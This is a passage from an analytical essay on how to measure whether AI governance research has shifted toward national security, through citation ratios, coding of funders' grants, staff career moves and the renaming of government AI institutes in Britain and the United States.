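That would count against the claim that governance researchers developed a preference for security sources. The doubling would still matter, because a field that takes a fifth of its references from security work may come to share some of that work's assumptions. Funders could also still have influenced what governance researchers read, if their grants paid for the extra security publications.

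Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison for AI as a whole in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*. They found that other fields, including the social sciences, did not cite AI research in proportion to its growing output.

It is difficult to estimate what work was available to cite. Authors writing in 2025 mostly cite work from earlier years, when security made up less of the literature. If security made up 16% of the work they could realistically have used, the ratio would be 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25, and the conclusion would reverse. *MAIR* (2021), a study of research on explaining AI decisions, accounted for timing by comparing 16 papers that policy documents had cited with 10,000 random selections of papers published early enough for the same documents to cite. An analyst could generate random reference lists for governance papers in the same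 way.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as relevant. Including every engineering paper on military drones would raise security's share of the available literature and lower the ratio. It would be sensible to publish the ratio under both a narrow and a broad definition, and to treat a trend that appears under only one as unproven.

### How citation counts go wrong

Missing think-tank reports are probably the most serious problem, because security-oriented centres publish so much of their work as reports. Overton identifies research through DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles, and often misses works without one. It recognizes a reference to a policy document only if the document is already in its database.

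Suppose a governance paper has 40 references, 10 to reports from security centres and 30 to journal articles on other subjects. A database that detects 90% of the articles but 20% of the reports would find 27 articles and two reports, and put security's share at 7% instead of 25%. If the database later detected 60% of such reports, the measured share for an identical paper would be 18%, more than double the earlier figure, even though nothing about the papers had changed. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* checked for a related problem by leaving out citations that involved organisations new to the database, and found nearly identical trends.

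Critical citations also count as links, just as critics of the AI race count as users of race language. *Against Aschenbrenner* cites *Situational Awareness* to attack it, but a program would record the same link for an endorsement.

An author may also use a security centre's work for purposes unrelated to security. An economist might cite a centre's dataset on chip production to estimate how much electricity data centres will need. CSET reports that researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative used its AGORA dataset to map more than 1,000 AI governance documents by risk, industry and stage of development. A paper based on that work would cite CSET, a security-oriented centre, even if the paper were about AI in hospitals.

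Recent papers have had little time to attract citations. Asatani and colleagues found an average delay of one to two years between a paper's publication and its first policy citation. Security bodies could therefore appear less interested in governance research from 2025 than in older research merely because they had not yet cited the newer papers. Counting only the citations each paper receives in its first two years would make publication years comparable. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from an observatory run by CSET, adjusts for paper age by defining top-cited articles as the most cited 10% from each publication year. Neither adjustment is necessary when counting the works that governance papers cite.

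### A study that would test the claim

An adequate study would sample governance publications from every year since 2017, drawing separately from journals, think tanks and the catastrophic-risk community. The analyst would take the references from the documents rather than from a database. Two coders would classify each cited work by topic and record its publisher separately.

For a random sample of the security citations, the coders would also read the surrounding passage and record whether the author relied on the work, disputed it or only took data from it. The analyst would then calculate the use-to-availability ratio for each year, separately for people who already worked in the field at the start and those who joined later.

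A second sample, of documents on AI from defence ministries, security-oriented centres and legislative intelligence committees, would show whether these bodies increasingly cite governance research relative to how much of it exists. Interviews with their staff could help identify research they used but did not cite.

The critics' case would be strongest if the ratio rose among established governance researchers after the analyst excluded citations that disputed security work or only took data from it. A rise only among newcomers would suggest recruitment. If the ratio stayed near 1 while security's share of references grew, the most likely explanation would be a larger supply of security research, and the next question would be who paid for it.

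## Following the money

Critics who say that funders bought the shift toward security usually mean Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Readers can check much of what these critics say about the sums involved against its published grants, but the grants are weaker evidence about whether the money changed what researchers study.

### From grant records to a yearly series

The analyst assembles the grants, removes duplicates, spreads multi-year awards across the years they cover and adjusts for inflation. The analyst then assigns each grant two codes, one for the recipient's mission and one for the grant's stated purpose.

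Funders' databases are the best starting point because they give amounts, dates and often reasons, but one database is rarely enough. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation started by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. An analyst who used only Good Ventures' records could miss those donors' grants.

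Combining sources of grant data creates duplicates. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the same $55 million grant as an entry in Open Philanthropy's database, so adding the two would count the grant twice, for a total of $110 million. Searching for identical amounts won't catch every duplicate. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, a copy of another Open Philanthropy entry, shows "$12M" at the top and $11,510,081 in the text.

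Some possible duplicates can be settled only by contacting the funder or the recipient. The Hewlett Foundation records a $275,000 grant to CSET dated October 2024. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the same foundation among those who gave between $100,000 and $999,999 in 2025. These could be two grants, or one grant awarded in 2024 and received in 2025. Regranting causes a similar problem. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a comparison of the field's main funders, warns that some money may appear twice because funders give to organisations that make grants themselves.

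Adjusting for inflation matters for totals but not for security's share of a single year's funding, since it raises the security grants and the total by the same proportion. If prices rose by 25% between 2019 and 2025, $11 million spent in 2019 would be worth $13.75 million in 2025 dollars.

### CSET's grants and a false decline

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* is the record to use for CSET's founding grant. It confirms the figure of $55 million over five years and dates the award to January 2019. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in general support in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years that August, bringing the total to $101.92 million. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, from Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, overstates the August grant by about $3 million.

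The table shows these three grants first by award year and then spread evenly over their terms. The $8 million grant has no stated term, so all of it appears under 2021.

| Year | By award date ($ million) | Spread over the term ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55.0 | 11.0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 11.0 |
| 2021 | 46.9 | 24.4 |
| 2022 | 0 | 24.0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 24.0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 7.6 |

If grants are counted in the year they were awarded, CSET's funding appears to collapse in 2020, the year it published *Mainframes*. A founding grant this large can also distort the figures for a whole field. Suppose all other AI governance grants came to $20 million a year in 2019 and 2020, none of it for security. Security's share would fall from 73% to zero if the analyst counted CSET's grant by award date, but stay at 35% if the analyst spread it over the years it covers.

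Even with grants spread over their terms, the figures show a decline that may not have happened. They drop by two-thirds in 2024 because the terms ended, but The Hoya reported that the money would sustain CSET through 2025. If CSET spent the whole sum evenly over the seven years through 2025, it had about $14.6 million a year from this funder, with no decline. For any centre that publishes audited accounts, these would be a better source than award terms because they show spending.

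CSET's list of donors in 2025 could mislead in the same way. Google.org and an individual donor, Craig Falls, each gave at least $1 million, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt gave between $100,000 and $999,999. Coefficient Giving is not listed, but the list covers gifts made that year, and CSET may still have been spending the earlier grants.

### Coding each grant twice

Coding by recipient shows which institutions funders supported, and coding by purpose shows what work they asked for. The two can give very different answers. In this invented example, funders give $100 million to AI governance research:

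| Recipient | Security purpose | Other purpose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-oriented centres | $25 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Other organisations | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| Total | $35 million | $65 million | $100 million |

Security received 60% of the money under one code and 35% under the other, so critics and defenders of the funders could each cite a correct figure. The 60% figure is better for judging whether funders built up security institutions, which might recruit staff and advise governments in ways that no grant description mentions. To judge whether funders commissioned more research on security, the 35% figure is better. Only $25 million counts as security under both codes, and $70 million counts under at least one.

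However, the defender's figure depends on how general support is coded. Suppose $20 million of the "other purpose" money was general support for security-oriented centres, which they could spend on whatever they liked. Coding it as "other" assumes they spent none of it on security, and coding it as "security" assumes they spent all of it that way. Since the money had no specified purpose, the result should be given as a range from 35% to 55%.

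An analyst could narrow the range by looking at what the centres published. If 70% of their publications were about security, the analyst could assign $14 million of the $20 million to security and report 49%. That is a reasonable estimate of how the centres used the money, but it is not evidence that the funding caused the publications, because it was calculated from them.

This problem affects all $101.92 million that Open Philanthropy awarded CSET. Two of the grants were for general support, and the first was to launch the centre. The whole sum counts as security funding if classified by recipient, but nobody outside CSET can divide it by purpose, because unrestricted money can pay for any of the centre's work. In 2025 that work included a study of nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contract awards and an analysis of how research funded by the National Institutes of Health improves human health.

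Funders' labels don't always show what a grant is for. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $3 million in 2022 for CSET's work on AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics. The description makes the purpose clear, but the foundation lists the type of support as "General Support/Program". An analyst who excluded everything labelled general support would miss one of the few CSET grants with a stated purpose that can be coded.

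Recipient coding is much faster, which is probably why people use it. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* assigned each of 89 organisations funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund to one or two causes, based on a brief look at its website. This works for a small group with a single project, but it would work badly for an organisation with many different projects, such as RAND.

### RAND, Horizon and Eric Schmidt

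RAND studies health and education as well as defence, so judged by its overall mission it is arguably not a security-oriented centre, although some of its units are. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million that October, both to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who had been CSET's first director. Three later gifts appear in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The most recent is in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*.

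| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training; a research fund on technology and security |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same, plus RAND's graduate school and a China studies centre |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training; the research fund |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
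| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

These gifts add up to $37 million. The August 2024 entry mentions another gift from the previous month, so the true total is higher.

Judged by purpose, the testing grant concerns the safety of AI systems, and the grant to the Technology and Security Policy Center can reasonably count as security. The other four gifts, worth $21 million, fund a mixture of activities with no breakdown of the amounts. Security's share of the $37 million could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 73%. Counting the China studies centre as security would not give an exact figure, because its budget could be most of the two gifts that mention it or a small part of them.

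The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship that places people with AI expertise in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Because it mainly trains staff, most of its funding should be counted separately from research grants. Granted AI, which compiles tax filings, lists $11.8 million in general support from Good Ventures to Horizon in 2023.

Horizon's funding for 2024 is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, also based on tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, the largest grant that year, and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants to charities, and the filings name the manager instead of the donor. The filing also gives the purpose of the $7.5 million as "HEALTH", so a program that relied on that label would classify the grant as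 medical funding.

Transformer places Schmidt and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technological competition, among the people and organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. It gives no figure for Schmidt's contribution to the project. The project's tax filings are the natural place to look for one, and any total for private security funding that omits his contribution is a minimum.

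Schmidt's giving also shows how coding grants by donor can mislead. Besides supporting CSET, he and his wife fund Schmidt Sciences, which the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates gave $10 million to AI safety research in 2025. Classifying all his money as security funding would misdescribe those grants.

### Security's share of the whole

To judge whether a funder favoured security, an analyst needs the total it gave to AI governance. For Coefficient Giving, the published totals cover a different and larger category. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives figures for its "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work":

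| Year | Amount committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion |

The two 2025 gifts to RAND listed above come to $12.5 million, less than 4% of that year's total. This small share doesn't answer the critics well, because the total includes a great deal of technical research that isn't about governance. The funder's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million in 2026, went to a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

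Independent estimates also have boundary problems. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that the funder made $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, based on adding up public grants from two of its funds. The $49 million gap between this estimate and the funder's own figure is larger than all the RAND gifts in the table.

The 2026 figure is especially easy to misread. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, so a series ending in July would look very different from one ending in August. Many of the commitments also run for several years, including $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI.

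Researchers could still calculate a governance total by classifying the grants one by one, but relying on the funder's internal categories has become riskier. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced in July that grants on American AI policy were moving to a new team. The old AI governance team became "AI Governance & International Policy". To anyone tracking the old team's grants across 2026, American policy funding may appear to fall only because the new team now makes those grants.

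The comparison should also include grants to groups without a security mission. One is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which works on AI standards, the control of computing power and international governance. The entry mentioned earlier lists $11.5 million for the institute over two years, or about $5.8 million a year, roughly half the annual rate of CSET's founding grant. No published study appears to have classified the field's grants by both recipient and purpose, so security's share of AI governance funding is unknown.

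### Separating government research from procurement

Governments spend far more on military AI than philanthropists spend on AI governance. Transformer reports that the American defence department's funding request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. It also reports contracts worth up to $10 billion for the software company Palantir and $249 million for Scale AI. Adding any of this to the grants above would misleadingly make the field look overwhelmingly militarized, because buying military software does not fund research on AI governance.

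A workable rule would include government awards that pay for research on the rules, testing or safety of AI, and exclude purchases of systems for the government's own use. The analyst would then code the included awards in the same two ways as private ones. A public grant to a security centre may not be for security research. In 2025, for example, the National Science Foundation supported a CSET workshop on open science and the study of how research works.

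Spending by government institutes needs its own column, because Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ researchers directly, and a database of grants would miss those salaries. The institutes' budget figures would have to come from government accounts.

### What the funders wanted

Critics argue that funders steered the field toward rivalry with China. Transformer's evidence mostly concerns influence on government, such as the role people from CSET played in the chip controls. Transformer also points out that Dario Amodei credited a RAND draft for the "entente strategy", in which allied countries would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips.

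The funder's own statements support part of this reading. Muehlhauser, its head of AI governance grants, explained in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) that grants to CSET and the Wilson Center, another Washington think tank, were meant to improve advice to governments on issues such as "great power technology competition". Berger and Oehlsen went further in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), calling it very important for democracies to keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. A researcher hoping for a grant could easily notice this position on which countries should be ahead.

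Defenders reply that Open Philanthropy was paying for expertise, some of it meant to restrain the race. The case it published for CSET in 2019 supports them. It said that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms-race dynamics much worse. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig. Open Philanthropy's stated worry about CSET was that drawing attention to AI and security might bring premature regulation.

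CSET's later criticism of the arms-race narrative fits that intention. So does some of the work Muehlhauser praised in 2020, including proposals for cooperation on AI and studies of how to keep competition from causing catastrophic accidents, though the funder did not support all of it.

The funder also paid for research that contradicted alarming claims. Berger and Oehlsen describe two papers, both from groups the funder had supported, on whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. One found that models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of an attack. This is good evidence that the funder's grants did not require a particular conclusion about biological weapons. It is weaker evidence about China, because a funder can tolerate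 disagreement over biology and still expect its grantees to agree on which country should lead. Both groups were also working on a security question, even though their findings differed.

The timing does not fully support either side. Nearly all of CSET's money from Open Philanthropy was in place by August 2021, more than a year before the chip controls and ChatGPT, so the funder was not just following a field that had already turned to security. But Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. Official interest in the rivalry therefore came before the grant that critics blame for encouraging it.

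The CSET grants are mainly evidence that new people entered the field. They created a new institution and paid people to work there, many of whom came from intelligence and defence. To test whether funders also led existing researchers to take up security topics, an analyst would need to compare established governance groups that received money from the funder with similar groups that did not, and see whether the funded groups took up those topics more often afterwards. Rejected proposals would also help, but funders seldom publish them.

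Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder and also supports the Tarbell Center, where the article's writer is a resident journalist. This gives the outlet a reason to go easy on Coefficient Giving, but the article names the funder as one of the sources of the race narrative, so the funding does not obviously favour either side.

### A dispute over "the national security angle"

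An exchange on an online forum shows how hard it is to infer a purpose from a phrase. Donors had been advised to support the Center for AI Safety Action Fund because it could focus on "the national security angle" of AI safety. One participant objected, suspecting that the phrase was a euphemism for weakening China and extending American dominance, with perhaps a small benefit to safety, and worried that Open Philanthropy had funded too much work of this kind. Another replied that particular measures could be defended on narrower grounds, for instance that checking the location of exported chips would help a government enforce existing rules.

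The recommendation came from someone advising donors, not from a funder describing its own aims. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* reproduces part of the same list of organisations and credits it to an "Appendix A5", which appears to belong to *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a post arguing for more advocacy on AI safety after that group closed. So the phrase is the post's wording, and the objector did not claim that Open Philanthropy had funded the Action Fund.

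In support of the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimated that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. It said the chips powered missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs. The Action Fund names an adversary, but the remedy it supports is an ordinary bill before Congress, so its argument would not count as threat-based framing under the codebook described earlier.

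A grant for this campaign would have a security purpose but go to an organisation whose name suggests safety, so coding grants by recipient could easily miss that purpose. The grant would also pay for lobbying, so an analyst measuring AI governance research should leave it out.

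## Tracking staff moves and changes in institutional mandate

Grants pay for jobs, and the people hired bring their own contacts and views about what is urgent. Critics point to researchers who went to work in the White House and to government institutes that dropped "safety" from their names. No published study appears to have measured such changes across AI governance research, so most of the evidence concerns a few well-known people and institutions.

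### Building a career dataset

A career dataset should start with everyone who worked at a chosen set of organisations, including people who never worked for a security body. An analyst could collect one archived copy of each organisation's staff page per year, then trace each person's later jobs through CVs and official biographies. Starting from names in news articles would inflate the measured rate of moves into government, because journalists tend to write about people who made that move.

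Some departing staff's destinations will be missing, probably not at random, since people who join intelligence agencies often don't disclose it. If 300 people left, and the analyst traced 30 to security bodies but lost track of 45, between 10% and 25% moved into security.

The direction of staff moves matters as much as their number, so analysts should count departures, arrivals and returns separately. When a researcher joins a defence ministry, the ministry may listen more to AI researchers, but the field loses someone interested in security, at least for a while. The research itself changes when officials arrive from security bodies, or when researchers return from them with new interests.

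Time in government may also change how people write. In an online discussion of China policy, one participant guessed that AI policy researchers had adopted harder views after working in Washington, where people are penalized for doubting the urgency of beating China. An analyst could test this by comparing what researchers published before and after a government job with what colleagues who stayed published over the same years. Suppose threat-based work rose from 30% to 45% of the movers' publications and from 20% to 30% of the stayers'. The movers' share would have risen only five points more than the stayers'. It would also have started ten points higher, so much of the movers' interest in security would have come before the job.

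### Coding what the job was for

"Went into government" is too broad a category, and even the name of a department can mislead.

| Destination | Main function | Why the name is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advice on science and technology | It has had a national security division |
| Commerce Department | Trade, standards and economic data | One bureau runs export controls, while another agency writes technical standards |
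| Defence department | Armed forces and weapons | It also pays for basic research at universities |
| Intelligence agencies | Collecting and analysing secret information | Their research agency, IARPA, funds a good deal of open academic work |
| Congress | Legislation and oversight | An armed services committee and a health committee do different work |

The analyst should code the post itself as security, mixed or other, and publish two sets of totals, one counting mixed posts as security and one counting them as other. Two people should code the posts independently, as with publications, because a title such as "technology adviser" could fit any of the three categories.

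### Why famous cases do not give a rate

Suppose that the field's organisations grow between two periods, and that the analyst manages to trace everyone who leaves. All the numbers are invented.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| People who left | 40 | 300 |
| Of those, moved to a security body | 6 | 30 |
| Share of leavers | 15% | 10% |
| All staff | 400 | 1,200 |
| Share of all staff | 1.5% | 2.5% |

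Five times as many people moved to security bodies in the second period as in the first, so a journalist looking for examples would find many more of them. But the share of leavers who made that move fell from 15% to 10%. This drop is weak evidence of a trend, because the shares would have been equal if two fewer leavers had moved to security bodies in the first period.

In the last row, by contrast, an employee's chance of moving to a security body increased because staff turnover rose from 10% to 25%, even though leavers became less likely to choose one. The share of leavers who join security bodies is the better measure of whether security jobs became more attractive than other jobs. The share of all staff who do so is more useful for judging how many ties the field has to security bodies. A list of six or 30 famous names isn't enough to calculate either share.

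### Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan

The best-known cases are three men who worked at CSET before joining the Biden White House.

| | Before CSET | At CSET | In the Biden White House | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; later director of IARPA | Founding director | Senior posts on technology and national security, 2021–22 | President of RAND |
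| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council and Pentagon staff | Senior fellow | Senior director for technology and national security | Anthropic |
| Ben Buchanan | Cybersecurity research at Harvard | Head of research on AI and cybersecurity | Posts on technology and national security; special adviser on AI | Johns Hopkins University |

Matheny's career looks different depending on where the dataset begins. If it begins with his time at Oxford, he appears as a scholar of human extinction who moved into intelligence work, but if it begins in 2018, he appears as an intelligence official who founded a research centre. Chhabra had also worked on national security before CSET existed. Both careers fit better with the idea that people already interested in security entered the field than with the idea that CSET turned AI governance researchers toward security.

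Transformer, relying on a *WIRED* report, names all three among the people behind the October 2022 chip controls. The dates make a connection plausible. Matheny urged Congress in September 2020 to restrict exports of chip-making equipment. Saif Khan, who had repeatedly argued for such controls in CSET publications, joined the National Security Council in April 2021.

It is harder to tell how much these staff moves influenced the export controls. Matheny left for RAND in July 2022, three months before the Commerce Department's export bureau issued the controls. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had also recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021. That recommendation isn't fully independent evidence, because Matheny was one of the commissioners, but other commissioners with no tie to CSET supported it too. Drafts of the rule and interviews with the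 officials who wrote it would be better evidence than career histories.

The office where someone worked is also weak evidence of which policies they favoured. In a conversation published by The Cipher Brief (2024), Buchanan said that the administration's AI policies were consistent and that the same people had written them. He mentioned the chip controls, but he began with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document on issues such as discrimination and privacy. Alondra Nelson's team at the science office published the blueprint the same week the Commerce Department issued the controls. A dataset that coded the whole science office as a security body would count Nelson's team as evidence of securitization.

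### Moves in the other direction

People also move from government into research. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, joined CSET in February 2022. Chris McGuire worked on technology in the Biden White House before becoming a senior fellow at a think tank, as he recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. These arrivals are more direct evidence of the securitization of research than Matheny's or Buchanan's departures are.

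Chhabra's latest move should be recorded in a separate column. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he speaks for Anthropic and says the company emphasizes export controls because it considers hardware America's advantage for the next several years. Although he once worked at a research centre, his statement is evidence about a company's position.

In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Helen Toner, who has been at CSET since it opened, describes colleagues rotating in and out of government. She also describes influence that would not appear in a dataset of careers. CSET advised the Biden administration on restricting American investment abroad, asking officials whether they had the information they would need to enforce the rules. She also credits CSET's example with helping to inspire work at other think tanks, including RAND's large programme on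 emerging technology and national security. If she is right, CSET changed what RAND's researchers study without anyone changing employer, although Matheny's move from CSET to RAND is an obvious alternative explanation.

Toner comes from the AI safety community, but by her account most of her colleagues at CSET do not share that community's expectation that human-level AI is imminent, and some came from intelligence agencies. Coding all of CSET's staff as "AI safety researchers who moved into security" would misstate the direction of many of their careers.

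Horizon's fellowship would be a good place to start a proper count. Each cohort is a complete list of people who began in the same year, and their first placements have known dates. Transformer lists the types of host during the Biden presidency but not the number of fellows in each. An analyst would also need finer categories, because a fellow on an intelligence committee and a fellow in a senator's personal office would both count as "Congress".

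Analysts also need to know where fellows work after their placements end. Placements are temporary and fellows don't fully control them, so the first job afterwards may be better evidence of their interests. Following applicants who narrowly missed selection would also help. If they took security jobs just as often, the fellowship probably did not cause the fellows' moves.

### Reading a whole witness list

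A small exercise shows the value of going through a complete list. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project"-style programme for AI. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety, and in an online discussion some of its participants worried that their community had encouraged the recommendation. One of them looked through the list of people who had testified to the commission.

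Two of the testimonies came from CSET, the one organisation the reader recognized as close to effective altruism. Neither clearly called for an arms race. The reader thought both had a vaguely pro-race tone, but had only skimmed them.

That is weak evidence against the idea that the community persuaded the commission to make its recommendation. It is still better than quoting one alarming witness, because the reader started with everyone who testified and reported a result that didn't fit the worry. But the reader did not give the total number of witnesses, so we can't calculate a share to compare with other years. Looking for familiar organisations would also miss witnesses who had left them for government posts, and witness lists don't include private briefings.

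In the discussion that followed, one participant remembered CSET's early work as an effort to correct exaggerated fears of Chinese AI, while another saw its work on export controls as a central example of hostility toward China. Both descriptions can be accurate, so a careful version of the exercise would need a second reader and the codebook's separate questions about topic, frame and stance.

### What to compare when an institute changes its name

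To find out whether an institute's work changed along with its name, an analyst should compare its stated mandate, budget, staff and publications before and after the renaming. The comparison should allow for a delay, because research takes months or years, and a study published a month after the renaming almost certainly began under the old name.

These changes can also happen separately. An institute could keep its mandate but lose half its budget, or hire former intelligence officers to continue the same tests. A study of the renaming alone would miss both changes.

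### Britain's AI Security Institute

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the first AI safety institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical government bodies with a clear mandate to govern the safety of advanced AI. But the British institute's work included security from its opening in November 2023. Its initial plans included testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as well as studying AI's effects on society and the loss of control of AI systems.

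When the UK government announced the name AI Security Institute in February 2025, it emphasized weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It created a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, so the institute's stated mandate did narrow. But the institute already covered much of what the new name refers to, and it still gives its purpose as helping to make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

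Its recent publications are similarly mixed. One compares the hacking abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones, and a coder would probably classify it as computer security. Recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025. Another paper, published in *Science*, is about how conversational AI persuades people. It could be a study of foreign propaganda or of ordinary political advertising, depending on its research question.

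Two senior appointments could be cited as evidence for or against a shift toward national security, so the backgrounds of the institute's whole staff, year by year, would be more informative. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, came to the institute from OpenAI and had earlier helped found GovAI.

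The available budget figures compare countries rather than years, so they don't show whether the British institute's budget grew after it became a "security" institute. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that of its American counterpart, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives a ratio of about eight. Transformer starts from an American budget of $15 million and ABC News from $10 million, so both imply that the British institute receives somewhere around $80 million to $90 million a year.

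### Three names for one American centre

The U.S. AI Safety Institute has changed names twice in less than two years. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* presents CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

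Observers disagreed about the first change. FedScoop reported that the centre's main role looked more or less the same, and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, also saw the core mission continuing. But Carvão (2025) argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

Lutnick's statement is mixed evidence of securitization. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", yet he also promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards and treated security as a reason to keep testing.

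The centre's security work also began before it was renamed. In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, set up a taskforce to test AI for national security risks, with members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency. Dating the start of this work to the renaming would place it more than six months too late.

The attention to foreign rivals did change. In March 2026, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, listed five focus areas, including tracking competition between the United States and China and protecting American AI from adversaries. The current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, calls for assessments of "adversary" systems, including possible backdoors, and for American "dominance" of international standards. It also involves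 the centre in evaluations with defence and intelligence agencies.

The mandate covers a clear security topic and names a type of opponent, but most of its measures are ordinary. The centre makes voluntary agreements with companies, conducts unclassified tests and helps industry write voluntary standards. Under the codebook described earlier, the mandate would not count as threat-based framing, because it calls for no exceptional measures. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the centre arrange classified evaluations as well. That would be a larger change than either renaming, but it would still be made through normal legislation.

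Unusually, the reason for the second renaming had almost nothing to do with the institute's work. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. The opening duties in the earlier mandate, NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, match the current ones word for word except that "SI" has replaced "AI". A keyword search for "AI" would find fewer federal documents after September 2026 even if agencies wrote just as much about the subject.

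### Money, leaders and missing reports

The centre's basic budget has barely changed. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* gives an initial budget of $10 million in March 2024, the same annual figure that ABC News reported in November 2026. Transformer's figure of $15 million a year is higher because it includes half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan expects of it, so its current budget would cover only part of that work.

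CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). This looks more like a political struggle over who controls the centre, and none of it shows a shift toward security staff.

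In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to both the director of science policy and the national cyber director. A career dataset would need a rule for such cases, since the cyber director has a security function and the science policy director mostly does not. It would be sensible to code the officials as "mixed" until someone establishes what they do. Their names were not public, so a dataset built from biographies would miss them.

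The publications are the most misleading part of the record. Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House on 26 June about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. Transformer reports that the halt happened that month but that testing continued. The halt evidently did not cover everything, because NIST lists later work, including an assessment of GLM-5.2 (a Chinese model released on 16 June), an item on that model's August successor, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing.

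An order to withhold reports would distort any count of what the centre studies if the order mainly covered American models. Suppose the centre tests eight American and eight Chinese models a year and publishes a report on each. If it had to withhold the American reports, the share of its published assessments that concern a foreign rival would rise from half to all, even though its staff were doing the same work. An analyst could avoid this distortion by counting tests instead of reports, provided the centre disclosed the tests.

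### The Frontier Security Institute

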